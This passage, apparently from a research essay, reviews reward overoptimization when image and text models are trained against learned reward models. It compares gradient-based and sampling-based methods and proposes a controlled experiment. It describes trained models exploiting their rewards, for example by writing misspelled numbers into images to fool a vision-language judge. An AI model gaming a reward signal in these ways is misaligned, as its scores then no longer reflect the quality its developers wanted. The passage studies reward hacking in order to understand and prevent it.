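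### How much faster the gradient is

Clark and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4, a public text-to-image model, using the names of 45 common animals as prompts. The reward was the LAION aesthetic predictor, a network trained on human ratings to score images from 1 to 10. DDPO reached a score of 7.4 after 50,000 reward queries. This result came from a rerun by DDPO's developers, whose original code for this reward had a bug. DRaFT maximized the score more than 200 times faster than DDPO.

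The speed-up is 200-fold counted in queries but only about 13-fold counted in updates. DDPO's published settings make four updates for every 256 images, so 50,000 queries correspond to about 780 updates. A 200-fold saving reduces the 50,000 queries to 250 images, or about 60 updates at DRaFT's batch size of four. The experiment also doesn't isolate the value of the gradient, because the methods used different learning rates and DRaFT trained only LoRA weights (small matrices added to the frozen network), while DDPO's standard setup trained the whole denoising network.

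A more complete gradient did not always help. Propagating the gradient through all 50 steps made it explode, and it was nearly perpendicular to the gradient from the last step alone. Clark and colleagues also trained on Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2), a reward model fitted to people's choices between pairs of images. The base model scored 0.270. Training through all 50 steps raised the score to 0.303, training through only the last step raised it to 0.347, and averaging the last-step gradient over several noise draws raised it to 0.354. The fastest methods thus used a biased gradient, because the exact one was unstable.

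### What the gradient-trained models exploited

On the animal prompts, the images improved at first, but the models eventually collapsed to producing very similar high-scoring images. Clark and colleagues tried randomly disabling parts of the aesthetic predictor during training, but the models collapsed even with 95% of the units disabled. Rewarding differences between images in the same batch restored some variety, but it lowered the aesthetic score and could make the images overly stylized.

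Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that, without a penalty, the best policy produces only the top-scoring image, and the same holds for text. They conclude that reward hacking is unavoidable and doesn't come from deficiencies in the reward. That conclusion holds if reward hacking means a loss of diversity. But a perfect reward model would cause the same collapse, so near-identical images are not in themselves evidence that training found an error in the reward model. Disabling units doesn't prevent the collapse, because it only replaces one reward function with another that has its own top-scoring image. The proof applies equally to DDPO.

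Other results from DRaFT are better evidence of exploitation. When the reward was the similarity between image and prompt, as measured by the CLIP network, the similarity kept rising while image quality degraded. Some models trained on human preferences drew elaborate pictures even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. Training on a different preference model, PickScore, raised the HPSv2 score from 0.270 to only 0.288, about a quarter of the gain from training on HPSv2 directly. The rest of the gain from training on HPSv2 may come partly from errors specific to that model and partly from real differences between the preferences the two models learned.

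Clark and colleagues tested whether the gradient would lead to adversarial examples, in which pixel changes too small for people to see can fool an image classifier. They trained the generator on prompts such as "mouse" and rewarded it when a classifier labelled the image "cat". The animals mostly kept their shapes but acquired visibly cat-like textures.

I suspect the generator itself explains this. Training changed a small set of weights shared by all images, and a pattern tuned to the pixels of one image would be hard to produce with those weights. A texture the model can already draw would be much easier. If so, a policy stays near the data manifold partly because of what it can readily produce, and this helps to some extent even when the policy receives the gradient. It doesn't guarantee that the policy stays there, though. When the researchers rewarded images that were hard to compress,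 long training led to strong high-frequency texture, an octopus with more than eight arms, and a loss of recognizable content.

### What DDPO exploited without the gradient

DDPO had a similar result on that task. When Black and colleagues rewarded large file sizes after JPEG compression, the model eventually stopped drawing anything recognizable and produced high-frequency noise. They write on the project page that on all of their objectives, the model eventually destroys any meaningful image content. To keep this out of their main comparisons, they manually picked the last checkpoint before each model began to deteriorate.

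DDPO also exploited a reward with no usable gradient. A vision-language model, LLaVA, described each image in words, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the prompt. The description was made of sampled tokens, so a pathwise gradient could not pass directly through it. When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the image model learned to write something resembling the number into the picture. One image shows eight turtles below the words "sixx ttutttas". LLaVA read the text instead of counting the animals. The exploit changed the visible content of the images, and DDPO found it using only scored samples.

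Black and colleagues also trained a model on four prompts with ImageReward, a human-preference model, and used the aesthetic predictor as a separate check. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 queries. Black and colleagues called the overoptimization neither severe nor unreasonably fast. At DDPO's usual settings, 25,000 queries are about 390 updates, so the protection against overoptimization didn't last long, at least on this prompt.

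Black and colleagues note that the base model never succeeded at some prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". Training with sampling still improved the model on these prompts, but only because what it learned from easier ones carried over. Shang and colleagues analysed this kind of sharing between related responses for text, and it could presumably spread exploits as well as skills.

### Comparisons at equal reward

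None of these results settles whether a model trained by backpropagating the reward's gradient is worse than one trained by sampling when both have the same proxy reward. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) come closest to testing this in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with AlignProp, DDPO and their own reinforcement learning method, and compared images from the models once each had reached an aesthetic score of about 7. They also plotted scores from reward models not used in training against the training reward, which shows how well each method's gains transfer to other measures.

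At equal aesthetic scores, the paper describes both the AlignProp and DDPO images as notably saturated in style, background and sunlight. It also says that reinforcement learning methods are relatively less susceptible to overoptimization but need more samples. The paper's own method did better than both AlignProp and DDPO on the transfer plots and, like DDPO, trains without the reward model's gradient. So the choice of gradient doesn't by itself determine how much quality a model loses for a given reward.

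One of their ablations compared DDPO with 2 and with 100 updates per batch of samples. Neither version received the input gradient. The version with 100 updates learned faster per reward query but overoptimized more at the same training reward. If updating more often makes exploitation worse per unit of reward, some of the harm attributed to gradient methods may come from aggressive optimization in general.

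A more recent comparison holds the training budget fixed instead of the reward. Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025), in *ReDiF*, trained 5- or 8-step image generators to imitate slower ones that take 50 or 256 steps. The reward was the similarity between the two generators' images, computed with CLIP alone or with CLIP and three other image-comparison networks. They trained with PPO or by backpropagating the reward, and measured image quality by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better).

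| Image set | Reward | FID before training | FID with PPO | FID with backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-64 | CLIP | 35.04 | 18.84 | 21.72 |
| ImageNet-64 | Four networks | 35.04 | 18.60 | 19.76 |
| COCO | CLIP | 31.45 | 27.42 | 31.82 |
| COCO | Four networks | 31.45 | 26.36 | 29.56 |

Tighkhorshid and colleagues offer a reason to think that sampling protects against exploitation of reward models. Backpropagation follows the reward networks' input gradient in every sample, including directions that raise the score without improving the image. PPO follows that gradient only on average, smoothed by the sampling noise, and limits the size of each update.

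The table doesn't establish that this happened. On COCO with the CLIP reward, backpropagation left FID almost where it started, which could mean that it exploited the reward or that it learned little. Knowing the reward each method reached would help to distinguish these explanations, but the methods weren't compared at equal reward. The backpropagation runs also used a sampler without added noise and cut off the gradient partway, as the researchers acknowledge. On ImageNet-64 with four networks, the gap of 1.16 is smaller than the standard deviation of 1.63 between PPO runs.

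PPO also overoptimized in this setting. When training continued past the planned budget, the reward stayed high or kept rising while the images developed artifacts. This happened sooner with 512×512-pixel images than with 64×64 ones. Tighkhorshid and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger space the policy searches.

No study appears to compare the two kinds of gradient at equal KL divergence from the base model, either in diffusion models or in flow models, close relatives that turn noise into images by following a learned velocity. Recent papers do make controlled comparisons of other choices. *iADD* (2026) compares methods at a fixed reward and at a fixed diversity, and finds that adding a KL penalty makes training more robust to reward hacking but doesn't match the paper's own method without one. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a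 KL penalty slows the growth of the reward, but that runs with and without it exploit the reward in similar ways once their rewards are comparable. Slowing training can therefore delay exploitation without preserving more quality at a given proxy reward. Whether withholding the reward model's gradient has only this effect remains to be tested.

### When the estimator causes the damage

A gradient method can also produce bad images when the reward model has no errors. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) shows this for reward guidance, which uses the reward to steer each image during sampling without changing the generator's weights. The goal is to draw images from the distribution proportional to $\rho(x)e^{\lambda r(x)}$, where $\rho$ is the original distribution. This is the optimal KL-penalized policy from the previous section, with $\lambda = 1/\beta$.

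Steering exactly requires, for each partly denoised image $x_t$, the average

$$h_t(x_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda r(x_1)}\,\big|\,x_t\big]$$

over all the finished images it could still become, here written $x_1$. The sampler then moves in the direction that increases $\log h_t$. Computing the average exactly is usually impossible, so practitioners estimate it from a few possible finished images, sometimes only one. With one image, $\log h_t$ becomes simply $\lambda r(x_1)$. The gradient then ignores the spread of possible outcomes and pushes too hard.

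To isolate the effect, Dandapanthula and Boffi take $\rho$ to be a normal distribution and the reward to be $-\|x-a\|^2$, which is highest at $a$. Everything then has an exact formula, and the outcome along a direction with original variance $\sigma^2$ depends only on $\lambda\sigma^2$.

| $\lambda\sigma^2$ | Shift of the mean towards $a$, exact | Shift, one-sample estimate | Variance kept, exact | Variance kept, one-sample estimate |
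|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 108% | 33% | 14% |
| 4 | 89% | 121% | 11% | 0.03% |

The one-sample estimate overshoots the target and removes nearly all of the variety. The output would probably look like reward hacking to a person, even though the reward is exactly what its designer intended. Using more samples helps very slowly. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that the distance between the $k$-sample and one-sample results grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{\log k}$. Weakening the guidance by the right amount at each step removes the bias completely when the original distribution has the same variance in every direction, and it also helped in their experiments with FLUX.1, a large text-to-image model.

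They also give a case in which the gradient doesn't help find high rewards. Suppose the original distribution has two equal, symmetric clusters, one on each side of zero, and the reward is 0 on the positive side and $-R$ on the negative side. The reward is constant on each side, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and guided samples land on the positive side only half the time, however large $R$ is. Keeping the best of five guided samples gives one on the positive side about 97% of the time. If the positive side were an exploit, best-of-n would therefore find it much more reliably than the gradient alone.

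This analysis can't directly explain DRaFT's collapse, because it concerns steering at sampling time and DRaFT does not estimate $h_t$. But it complicates comparisons based only on the look or variety of the output. The gradients available for text are also biased, so a worse result from a straight-through estimator could come from that bias, from errors in the reward model, or from both.

### What carries over to text

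The image experiments remove one of the two obstacles that language models face, because images vary continuously while tokens are discrete. DDPO does not use the reward model's gradient. Each of its samples is the current average plus a small random change, and comparing the scores of many samples shows which changes raise the reward. DDPO therefore makes a noisy estimate of a smoothed version of the gradient that DRaFT computes directly. Comparing the two methods tests the effect of a noisier gradient when outputs are continuous.

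Sampled text gives no information about how small changes would affect the reward, because tokens are discrete and have no intermediate values. An image can change gradually into an exploit through many versions, each scoring slightly higher than the last. A strange string that exploits the reward model may have few such intermediate versions, so sampling could delay exploitation longer in text than in images.

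Discreteness also limits the gradient method. A pixel can change by an amount too small to see, and the gradient predicts the effect of such a small change on the score well. It is less reliable for the much larger change from one word to another. Diffusion models that generate text also have this problem, since they must eventually produce real tokens. The largest speed-up the gradient can achieve on text could therefore be much smaller than the 200-fold speed-up for images.

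## Language models given the reward model's gradient

People proposed using the gradient for text before anyone tested it carefully. In Gwern's plan for folk tunes, a program would look up a tune's embeddings, compute how the reward model's score changes with each of them, move them all slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeat. Gwern foresaw that it would be difficult to turn the embeddings back into notes at the end. The real tokens' embeddings are scattered through a space with thousands of dimensions, and a vector that has moved freely through that space may not end up close to any of them. Replacing it with the nearest real token can lose most of the score it had gained.

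In the 2020 forum discussion, the reader who mentioned CHAI asked whether Gwern knew of anyone who had tried the plan with real or simulated human feedback, and was curious how much the gradient would help. Gwern knew of no one, and attributed this to researchers' habit of adjusting a model's parameters to fit the data rather than holding the parameters fixed and adjusting the data.

*nanoChatGPT*, a small personal project that the software index Ecosyste.ms dates to February 2023, was an early attempt at something similar. Its developer kept the policy and trained it by backpropagating through the reward with a straight-through estimator, but tested this only with a toy reward for producing words that contain "and". The policy learned to produce them, so the gradient reached it, but a reward that simple has no errors to exploit.

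### Backpropagation through sampled words

Nel made the most direct comparison for an ordinary language model. The method, GRADE, is based on a different way of drawing a token. For each candidate $i$, the program draws a random number $g_i$ from a fixed distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and adds it to the token's logit $\ell_i$. It then picks the token with the largest total. This picks each token with exactly its softmax probability, as ordinary sampling does, but all the randomness comes from numbers that don't depend on the policy.

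Picking the largest total still blocks the gradient, so GRADE also computes a softened version of the choice:

$$\tilde y_i=\frac{e^{(\ell_i+g_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(\ell_j+g_j)/\tau}}.$$

If two tokens' totals differ by 2, their weights are 98% and 2% at a temperature $\tau$ of 0.5, but 75% and 25% at 1.82. Plain GRADE feeds the mixture of embeddings to the reward model and back into the policy as context for the next token. The straight-through version, GRADE-STE, feeds the token with the highest total to both and uses the mixture only to compute the gradient.

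The task was to continue film reviews from the IMDB website in a positive tone. Nel froze Qwen3-4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters, and trained a small classifier on top of it to recognize positive reviews. The classifier was trained on 5,000 reviews and was more than 90% accurate on reviews outside the training set. It was the reward model, and a second copy of Qwen3-4B was the policy. Each prompt was the first sentence or two of a review, and the policy wrote up to 64 more tokens. Each of the four methods trained for 250 updates of 16 continuations, 4,000 in total, with the same learning rate and the same KL coefficient, $\beta=0.1$.

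| Method | Reward on held-out reviews | KL divergence from the starting model | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE-STE | 0.763 | about 10 to 12 nats | 2 hours |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 | near zero | 1 hour |
| GRADE, soft tokens only | 0.590 | not given | 2 hours |
| PPO | 0.510 | fell during training | 1.5 hours |

So the straight-through gradient raised the score faster per update, but it is harder to tell by how much because Nel doesn't report the starting model's score. REINFORCE had barely moved from that model, so its score of 0.617 may be close to where every method began. Nel also doesn't report repeated runs. The significance tests compare rewards from the last fifth of each training run, which shows that these runs differed but not that a second set would rank the methods in the same order. REINFORCE also finished in half the time, so it could have made twice as many updates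 in the same time.

Nel attributes the result to less noisy gradients, with a standard deviation of 0.003 for GRADE-STE against 0.050 for REINFORCE. These figures aren't relative to the size of the gradients, so a method whose gradients were all ten times smaller would have a standard deviation ten times lower without its gradients being more informative. The optimizer, a variant of Adam, largely cancels such differences in scale.

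In the run with soft tokens, the training reward, which the reward model gave to mixtures of tokens, stayed near 0.35, while the same policy scored 0.590 when it wrote real text. If mixtures made extremely high scores easy to reach, the training reward should have been the higher of the two. In this run, the reward model seems to have scored blurred input lower. The blur was heavy because Nel planned to lower the temperature from 2.0 to 0.5 over 2,000 steps but stopped after 250, when it had only reached about 1.82.

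### What the higher score cost

Nel scored the held-out reviews with the same reward model used in training. If the policy had learned to end every continuation with a string of praise that no reviewer would write, it would have scored equally well on new prompts. Nel reads the good held-out score as a sign of better generalization, and it does show generalization across prompts. But it can't reveal exploitation of the reward model, so the experiment only measures how quickly the policy gains reward.

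The KL figures give some reason for suspicion. With a penalty of 0.1 per nat, a divergence of 10 to 12 nats subtracts 1.0 to 1.2 from the reward. The reward is presumably the classifier's probability that a text is positive, which cannot exceed 1. GRADE-STE would then have finished between −0.2 and −0.4 on the objective that every run was supposed to maximize, well below REINFORCE at about 0.6 and below its own starting point. Unless the plotted divergence is on a different scale from the one in the loss, the biased gradient pushed the policy much further than the penalty should have allowed.

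GRADE-STE also moved the model much further than the task required. Suppose the starting model wrote clearly positive continuations half the time and clearly negative ones the other half. Raising the positive share to 76.3% while changing nothing else would take a divergence of about 0.15 nats. GRADE-STE's divergence was about 70 times that. The excess may be harmless drift, or it may be text that people would find odd. Nel prints no continuations and reports no second judge, so readers cannot tell which.

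### Using the gradient only to suggest words

GRADE-STE relies on the reward model's gradient to predict how the score would change if one word replaced another. *Cross-Entropy Games and Frost Training* (Renard, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable such predictions are, using a method that checks each suggested replacement before making it.

The policy was given the first 8 tokens of a story and a 64-token passage from later in it, and had to write an 8-token fill connecting them. The reward was the log-probability that a second model, the judge, assigned to the fill together with the passage that followed. Both models were Qwen3-14B. The researchers sampled several fills and ran a single backward pass through the judge to estimate the score of every possible one-token change. With 8 fills of 8 tokens and a vocabulary of about 150,000, that makes nearly ten million estimates.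 They computed exact scores only for the most promising changes. A changed fill replaced the original if it scored higher.

Before any training, they compared ways to choose which changes to check. Random changes gave no improvement. The best rule ranked changes by slope and skipped any token to which the policy gave a probability below one in ten thousand. Its best fill scored about 1 nat higher than the next-best rule's when they checked a single change, and about 2 nats higher when they checked 128. A difference of 2 nats means that the judge gave the text about seven times the probability. So the slopes carry information about swaps between whole words, which theory alone could not establish. But ranking by slope without the probability filter did worse however many changes they checked, because many of the top-ranked changes are implausible words, for which the slopes are less reliable.

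Renard and colleagues then trained policies using GRPO with and without these substitutions. For each prompt, ordinary GRPO sampled 8 fills, while their version sampled 4 and checked 4 substitutions, so both ran the judge forward 8 times. Across five random seeds, the version with substitutions always had the better best-of-8 score on held-out stories and kept more variety. The two versions had similar average rewards, with ordinary GRPO slightly ahead in some runs. Using the gradient therefore didn't make average reward improve faster, even though it required an extra backward pass.

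Substitution affects rare exploits differently, because it removes the factor of $p_k$ that keeps both kinds of gradient from moving a rare token much. A word with a probability of one in ten thousand would normally appear at a given position once in ten thousand samples. With substitution, it can enter the batch on the first step, provided its slope is high and its exact score confirms it, and the update then reinforces it as if the policy had written it. If a flawed reward model replaced the judge, this would probably find one-word exploits thousands of samples sooner. Nobody has tested this, and the gap-filling task can't, because the judge's probability defines success there and so has no gold reward to diverge from.

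### Guiding text diffusion models

Work on text diffusion models does use an outside judge. These models start from a fully masked response and fill it in step by step, in no fixed order. At each step, the model outputs a probability distribution over the vocabulary for every masked position. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) uses the reward model's gradient to adjust those distributions before each token becomes final. This steers generation without changing the model's weights, so it is not fine-tuning.

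To get a gradient, the reward model needs a complete response, and the masked positions have to contain something. Tejaswi and colleagues describe two options, each with its own error. Soft tokens put the average embedding $e_{\text{soft}}$ at each position, and the distance to the closest real token measures how foreign that input is to the reward model:

$$\mathcal D=\min_k\|e_{\text{soft}}-E_k\|,$$

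where $E_k$ is the embedding of token $k$. They call this the vocabulary error. The straight-through option samples a real token with embedding $e_{\text{hard}}$, so the vocabulary error is zero, but it applies the slope at that token to the mixture. The distance between the two,

$$\mathcal E=\|e_{\text{hard}}-e_{\text{soft}}\|,$$

is the approximation error. If a position is evenly split between two words whose embeddings lie a distance $d$ apart, and no other word lies nearer the midpoint, both errors equal $d/2$. Each option makes an error of the same size in a different place.

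EntRGi feeds the reward model a blend of the mixture and a real token's embedding, $(1-w)\,e_{\text{soft}}+w\,e_{\text{hard}}$. The weight $w$ is the entropy of the position's distribution, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, divided by the largest entropy possible. When the distribution is close to uniform, the reward model receives almost exactly a real token's embedding. When one token has nearly all the probability, it receives mostly the mixture, which is then close to that token's embedding. But an even split between two words also gives a low weight. Its entropy is 0.69 against a maximum of about 11, so $w$ is 0.06 and the reward model receives almost exactly the midpoint between the two words' embeddings. EntRGi therefore allows considerable vocabulary error wherever the probability is split among a few words.

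### Proxy reward beside an outside judge

The main experiments used Dream, a 7-billion-parameter diffusion model, and a 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. For each prompt, Tejaswi and colleagues generated four responses with every method and reported the highest reward among them. All methods except best-of-4 also used the reward model's gradient during generation. The researchers computed the rewards on the finished text, so the results did not include any score that existed only for mixtures of embeddings.

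To detect overoptimization, they added LMUnit, a 72-billion-parameter model that grades responses from 1 to 5. It graded each response on five criteria: whether the response addressed the request, was correct, was clear, covered the full question and was free of harmful content. The prompts came from three benchmarks.

| Method | Reward-Bench-2: proxy | LMUnit | JudgeBench: proxy | LMUnit | RM-Bench: proxy | LMUnit |
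|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 2.99 | 4.15 | 1.65 | 3.91 | 5.11 | 4.02 |
| Soft tokens | 3.95 | 4.22 | 2.30 | 3.97 | 5.45 | 4.02 |
| Straight-through | 3.62 | 4.22 | 1.87 | 3.93 | 5.11 | 4.00 |
| EntRGi | 3.91 | 4.25 | 2.44 | 3.98 | 5.70 | 4.04 |

No gradient method had a measurably lower LMUnit score than best-of-4, given standard errors of 0.01 to 0.03, and all of them scored higher on Reward-Bench-2. Moderate use of the reward model's gradient raised the proxy reward without lowering the outside judge's scores. This is evidence against the simplest version of the protection argument, in which any access to the gradient leads straight to adversarial text.

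An independent group, Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal (2026), got the same result in *FastGuide*. They reran EntRGi against best-of-4 on Dream and on LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, using the same three benchmarks. In all six combinations of model and benchmark, EntRGi scored higher than best-of-4, by 0.6 to 1.0 on the proxy reward and by 0.03 to 0.09 on the LMUnit judge.

The exceptions occurred, as one would expect, with the smallest reward model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. On RM-Bench, all three gradient methods raised the proxy score while the LMUnit score fell from 4.01 to between 3.95 and 4.00, though these drops are about as large as the uncertainty. With a 4-billion-parameter reward model, EntRGi raised both scores on every benchmark.

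A test for worse exploits should compare methods at equal proxy reward, but few of these comparisons do. On RM-Bench, the straight-through method and best-of-4 happen to have the same proxy reward, 5.11, and their LMUnit scores are 4.00 and 4.02. Thaker and colleagues also tested faster decoding schemes that give up part of the reward, which provides some other comparisons at close to equal proxy reward. On LLaDA, one guided scheme came within 0.1 of best-of-4's proxy reward on two benchmarks, and its LMUnit scores were 0.04 and 0.06 lower. Using the gradient could have caused this small drop, but so could the faster decoding, which fills in several words at once.

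Filling in several words at once is a particular problem under guidance. Thaker and colleagues counted pairs of words proposed together in which choosing the first made the second much less likely. Guidance raised the average from 1.04 such pairs per prompt to 2.47. The gradient adjusts each position separately, so the resulting words may not fit together. In one example, a guided model working out the length of a line segment wrote 5² where it needed 8² and got the wrong answer. The reward model scored that response far below the unguided one, so guidance had failed to raise the proxy reward rather than exploited it. Biased guidance can similarly damage images even when the reward is flawless.

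LMUnit is an imperfect gold measure because it is also a learned model. It is built on Qwen2.5, and most of the Skywork reward models in these tests come from the related Qwen3 family. If LMUnit and a reward model both overrate the same features, such as a confident tone, LMUnit's scores would not reveal the exploitation.

### How much faster guidance is

On images, using the gradient cut the number of reward queries by a factor of 200. Work on text diffusion has not shown a saving that large. Thaker and colleagues found that EntRGi took 3.5 to 4.4 times as long as best-of-4. In that time, a developer could draw about 16 samples and keep the best.

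The reported averages allow a rough estimate of how well the best of 16 unguided responses would score. On Reward-Bench-2, Dream's unguided responses averaged 1.38, and the best of four averaged 2.99. If the scores for a given prompt follow a normal distribution, its standard deviation must be about 1.6, and the best of 16 would average about 4.1, compared with EntRGi's 3.91. The same calculation gives about 3.4 on JudgeBench, where EntRGi reached 2.44, and about 6.6 on RM-Bench, where it reached 5.70. Real scores may have a longer tail on the low side, which would make these estimates too high. Sampling also compared well in Tejaswi and colleagues' timing test on 32 prompts. With one gradient step per token, EntRGi ran at the speed of best-of-4 and had a similar best score, slightly lower with the 0.6-billion-parameter reward model and slightly higher with the 1.7-billion-parameter one.

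The gradient helped the average response more than the best one. That would matter for training, where every sample counts.

### More gradient steps

All these tests apply mild optimization pressure. Best-of-4 sampling is only 0.64 nats from the starting model, and guidance in the main experiments took three gradient steps before each token. Tejaswi and colleagues also varied the number of steps from one to five. They report that the LMUnit score collapses beyond four steps, which they interpret as overoptimization, though the raw scores for RM-Bench change less sharply.

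| Reward model | Proxy after 1, 4 and 5 steps | LMUnit after 1, 4 and 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4.37, 4.62, 4.67 | 4.05, 4.07, 3.99 |
| 1.7 billion | 5.05, 6.06, 5.71 | 4.09, 4.14, 4.05 |
| 4 billion | 13.22, 13.47, 13.43 | 4.10, 4.16, 4.06 |

The fifth step lowered the judge's score by about 0.09 points on a five-point scale. For the two larger reward models, the proxy reward fell too, so the responses got worse by both measures. Only the smallest reward model fits the definition of overoptimization, because its proxy reward kept rising while the judge's score fell, but that rise of 0.05 is well within the noise.

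Reward-Bench-2 gives a better example, though Tejaswi and colleagues don't single it out. Going from one step to five with the 1.7-billion-parameter reward model raised the proxy reward from 3.74 to 4.90, but the LMUnit score only went from 4.27 to 4.29, which is no visible change in quality. The tests stop at five steps, so they don't show what stronger optimization would do.

### Training on guided text

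Steered responses can also serve as training data. In the method Tejaswi and colleagues call RGRL, the model writes responses while being steered, and each update makes those responses more probable. They compared it with diffu-GRPO, a version of GRPO for text diffusion models that uses only sampled responses and their scores. They ran both methods for 500 steps on prompts from real chatbot conversations, against the 0.6-billion-parameter reward model.

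RGRL reached higher rewards after the same number of steps. Its largest lead was 0.90 points, with Dream, which the researchers also express as a 70% improvement. The percentage means little because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. With LLaDA the lead was at most 0.52, partly because about half of the tokens in LLaDA's vocabulary have no counterpart in the reward model's and so receive no gradient. In wall-clock time, RGRL was faster in only one of four settings, by a factor of about 1.6.

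This is the closest anyone has come to making the comparison for text diffusion models: both methods start from the same policy and use the same reward model, but only one receives its gradient. However, the training results include only proxy rewards. The researchers report LMUnit scores for steering but not for training. They also penalized diffu-GRPO for drifting from the starting model, with $\beta=0.04$, while RGRL's loss has no such penalty, which may explain some of RGRL's lead. The reward model was the smallest of the three Qwen3 reward models, and guidance with it had slightly lowered the judge's score on RM-Bench.

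### The missing experiment

No published test on text seems to use both kinds of gradient and measure both KL divergence and gold reward, although all the components exist. Text doesn't meet the smoothness condition that *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) sets out for pathwise gradients, so the pathwise runs in such a test would need a straight-through estimator, which is biased.

An experiment could use Gao and colleagues' design, in which a large reward model supplies the gold reward and labels the proxies' training data. The policy and the proxies should come from one model family so that they share a vocabulary. One set of runs would train with GRPO or REINFORCE and another with the straight-through estimator, all with the same starting policy, prompts and proxy. The researchers would need to tune the learning rate separately for each method, because a shared rate can favour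 either one. They would also need to continue training well past the point where gold reward peaks, recording steps, reward queries, KL divergence, proxy reward and gold reward at every checkpoint. They could then compare the methods' gold reward at equal KL divergence and at equal proxy reward.

Training some runs on the gold reward itself would help. That reward has no errors to exploit, so any shortfall of the straight-through runs trained on it would have to come from the estimator. Researchers could then allow for that shortfall when they interpret the runs trained against the proxy.

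A second proxy, trained on the same labels from a different random initialization, would show what kind of exploit each method finds. If the policy's score rises on the first proxy but not on the second, the policy is exploiting a quirk of one network, the kind of error one would expect an input gradient to reveal. If both proxy scores rise while gold reward falls, the policy is exploiting a bias that both proxies got from the labels or the model family, such as a preference for longer responses, which sampling could probably find too.

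The comparison would take a modest amount of compute. At the speed of Nel's runs, 5,000 updates would take about 20 hours with REINFORCE and 40 with the straight-through estimator on one GPU, so three runs of each would take about 180 GPU-hours, not counting the search for learning rates. Researchers in other fields may make the comparison first. Tejaswi and colleagues cite DRAKES, which uses straight-through gradients to fine-tune models that design DNA and proteins, and Nel cites DiffRO, which applies the Gumbel technique to speech synthesis. A laboratory can test whether a protein works, and a listener can tell whether a sentence is intelligible, without relying on the reward model.

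## Overoptimization measured with PPO and best-of-n

Gao and colleagues were the first to run the sampling half of that experiment, using PPO and best-of-n, and others have since run it with newer models and different training methods. None of them gave the policy the reward model's input gradient, so their results show how much a policy can exploit a reward model using only text and scores.

### A large model in place of people

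In Gao and colleagues' experiment, every model had the GPT-3 architecture. The policy usually had 1.2 billion parameters and had already learned from human demonstrations to follow instructions. They sampled pairs of responses from the policy, scored both with the gold model and always marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. They made 100,000 of these comparisons, set aside a tenth for testing and trained the proxies on the rest. Afterwards they shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold reward of 0.8 is therefore 0.8 standard deviations above the starting policy's average.

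Apart from one set of runs, the PPO experiments had no KL penalty on the policy's distance from the starting model. PPO still slows drift from that model by limiting how much each update can change the policy.

The formula for best-of-n's divergence follows from a short calculation. Let $u$ be the fraction of the starting model's responses that score lower than a given response. For one random response, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is $n u^{n-1}$, because the other $n-1$ responses must all score lower. Best-of-n therefore multiplies each response's probability by $n u^{n-1}$, and

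$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\,\ln\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The derivation assumes that no two samples tie, which is false if the model keeps writing the same response. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares the formula with the exact divergence for models that have a limited number of equally likely responses. As n increases, the exact divergence levels off while the formula's value keeps growing. With ten such responses, the divergence can't exceed $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats, however large n is. The formula is more accurate for long free-form answers, which rarely repeat.

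### The two curves

With both methods, gold reward rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the curves in terms of $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. For best-of-n they found

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),$$

and for reinforcement learning

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between PPO and best-of-n. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how quickly gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ measures how strongly exploitation then reduces it. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient.

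Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. The best-of-n curve has slope $\alpha-2\beta d$, so it peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$, where gold reward is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives $\alpha/(2\beta)$, the value of $d$ at the peak, as the maximum score.) The reinforcement learning curve has slope $\alpha-\beta\ln d-\beta$, so it peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, where gold reward is $\beta d$.

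Gao and colleagues plot their fitted coefficients but don't print the values, so this example uses invented ones that reproduce the general pattern: $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=0.2$ for best-of-n, and $\alpha=0.36$ and $\beta=0.12$ for reinforcement learning. With these values, best-of-n peaks at $d=0.8/0.4=2$, or 4 nats, and reinforcement learning peaks at $d=e^{2}=7.4$, or 55 nats.

| KL divergence (nats) | n needed for best-of-n | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
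|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 4 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| 4 | about 150 | 0.80 (peak) | 0.55 |
| 5.9 | 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| 55 | about $10^{24}$ | out of reach | 0.89 (peak) |
| 100 | about $10^{44}$ | out of reach | 0.84 |

Whatever the coefficients, the best-of-n curve falls back to the starting policy's quality at twice the peak's $d$, or four times the peak's KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve does so at $e$ times the peak's $d$, or about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

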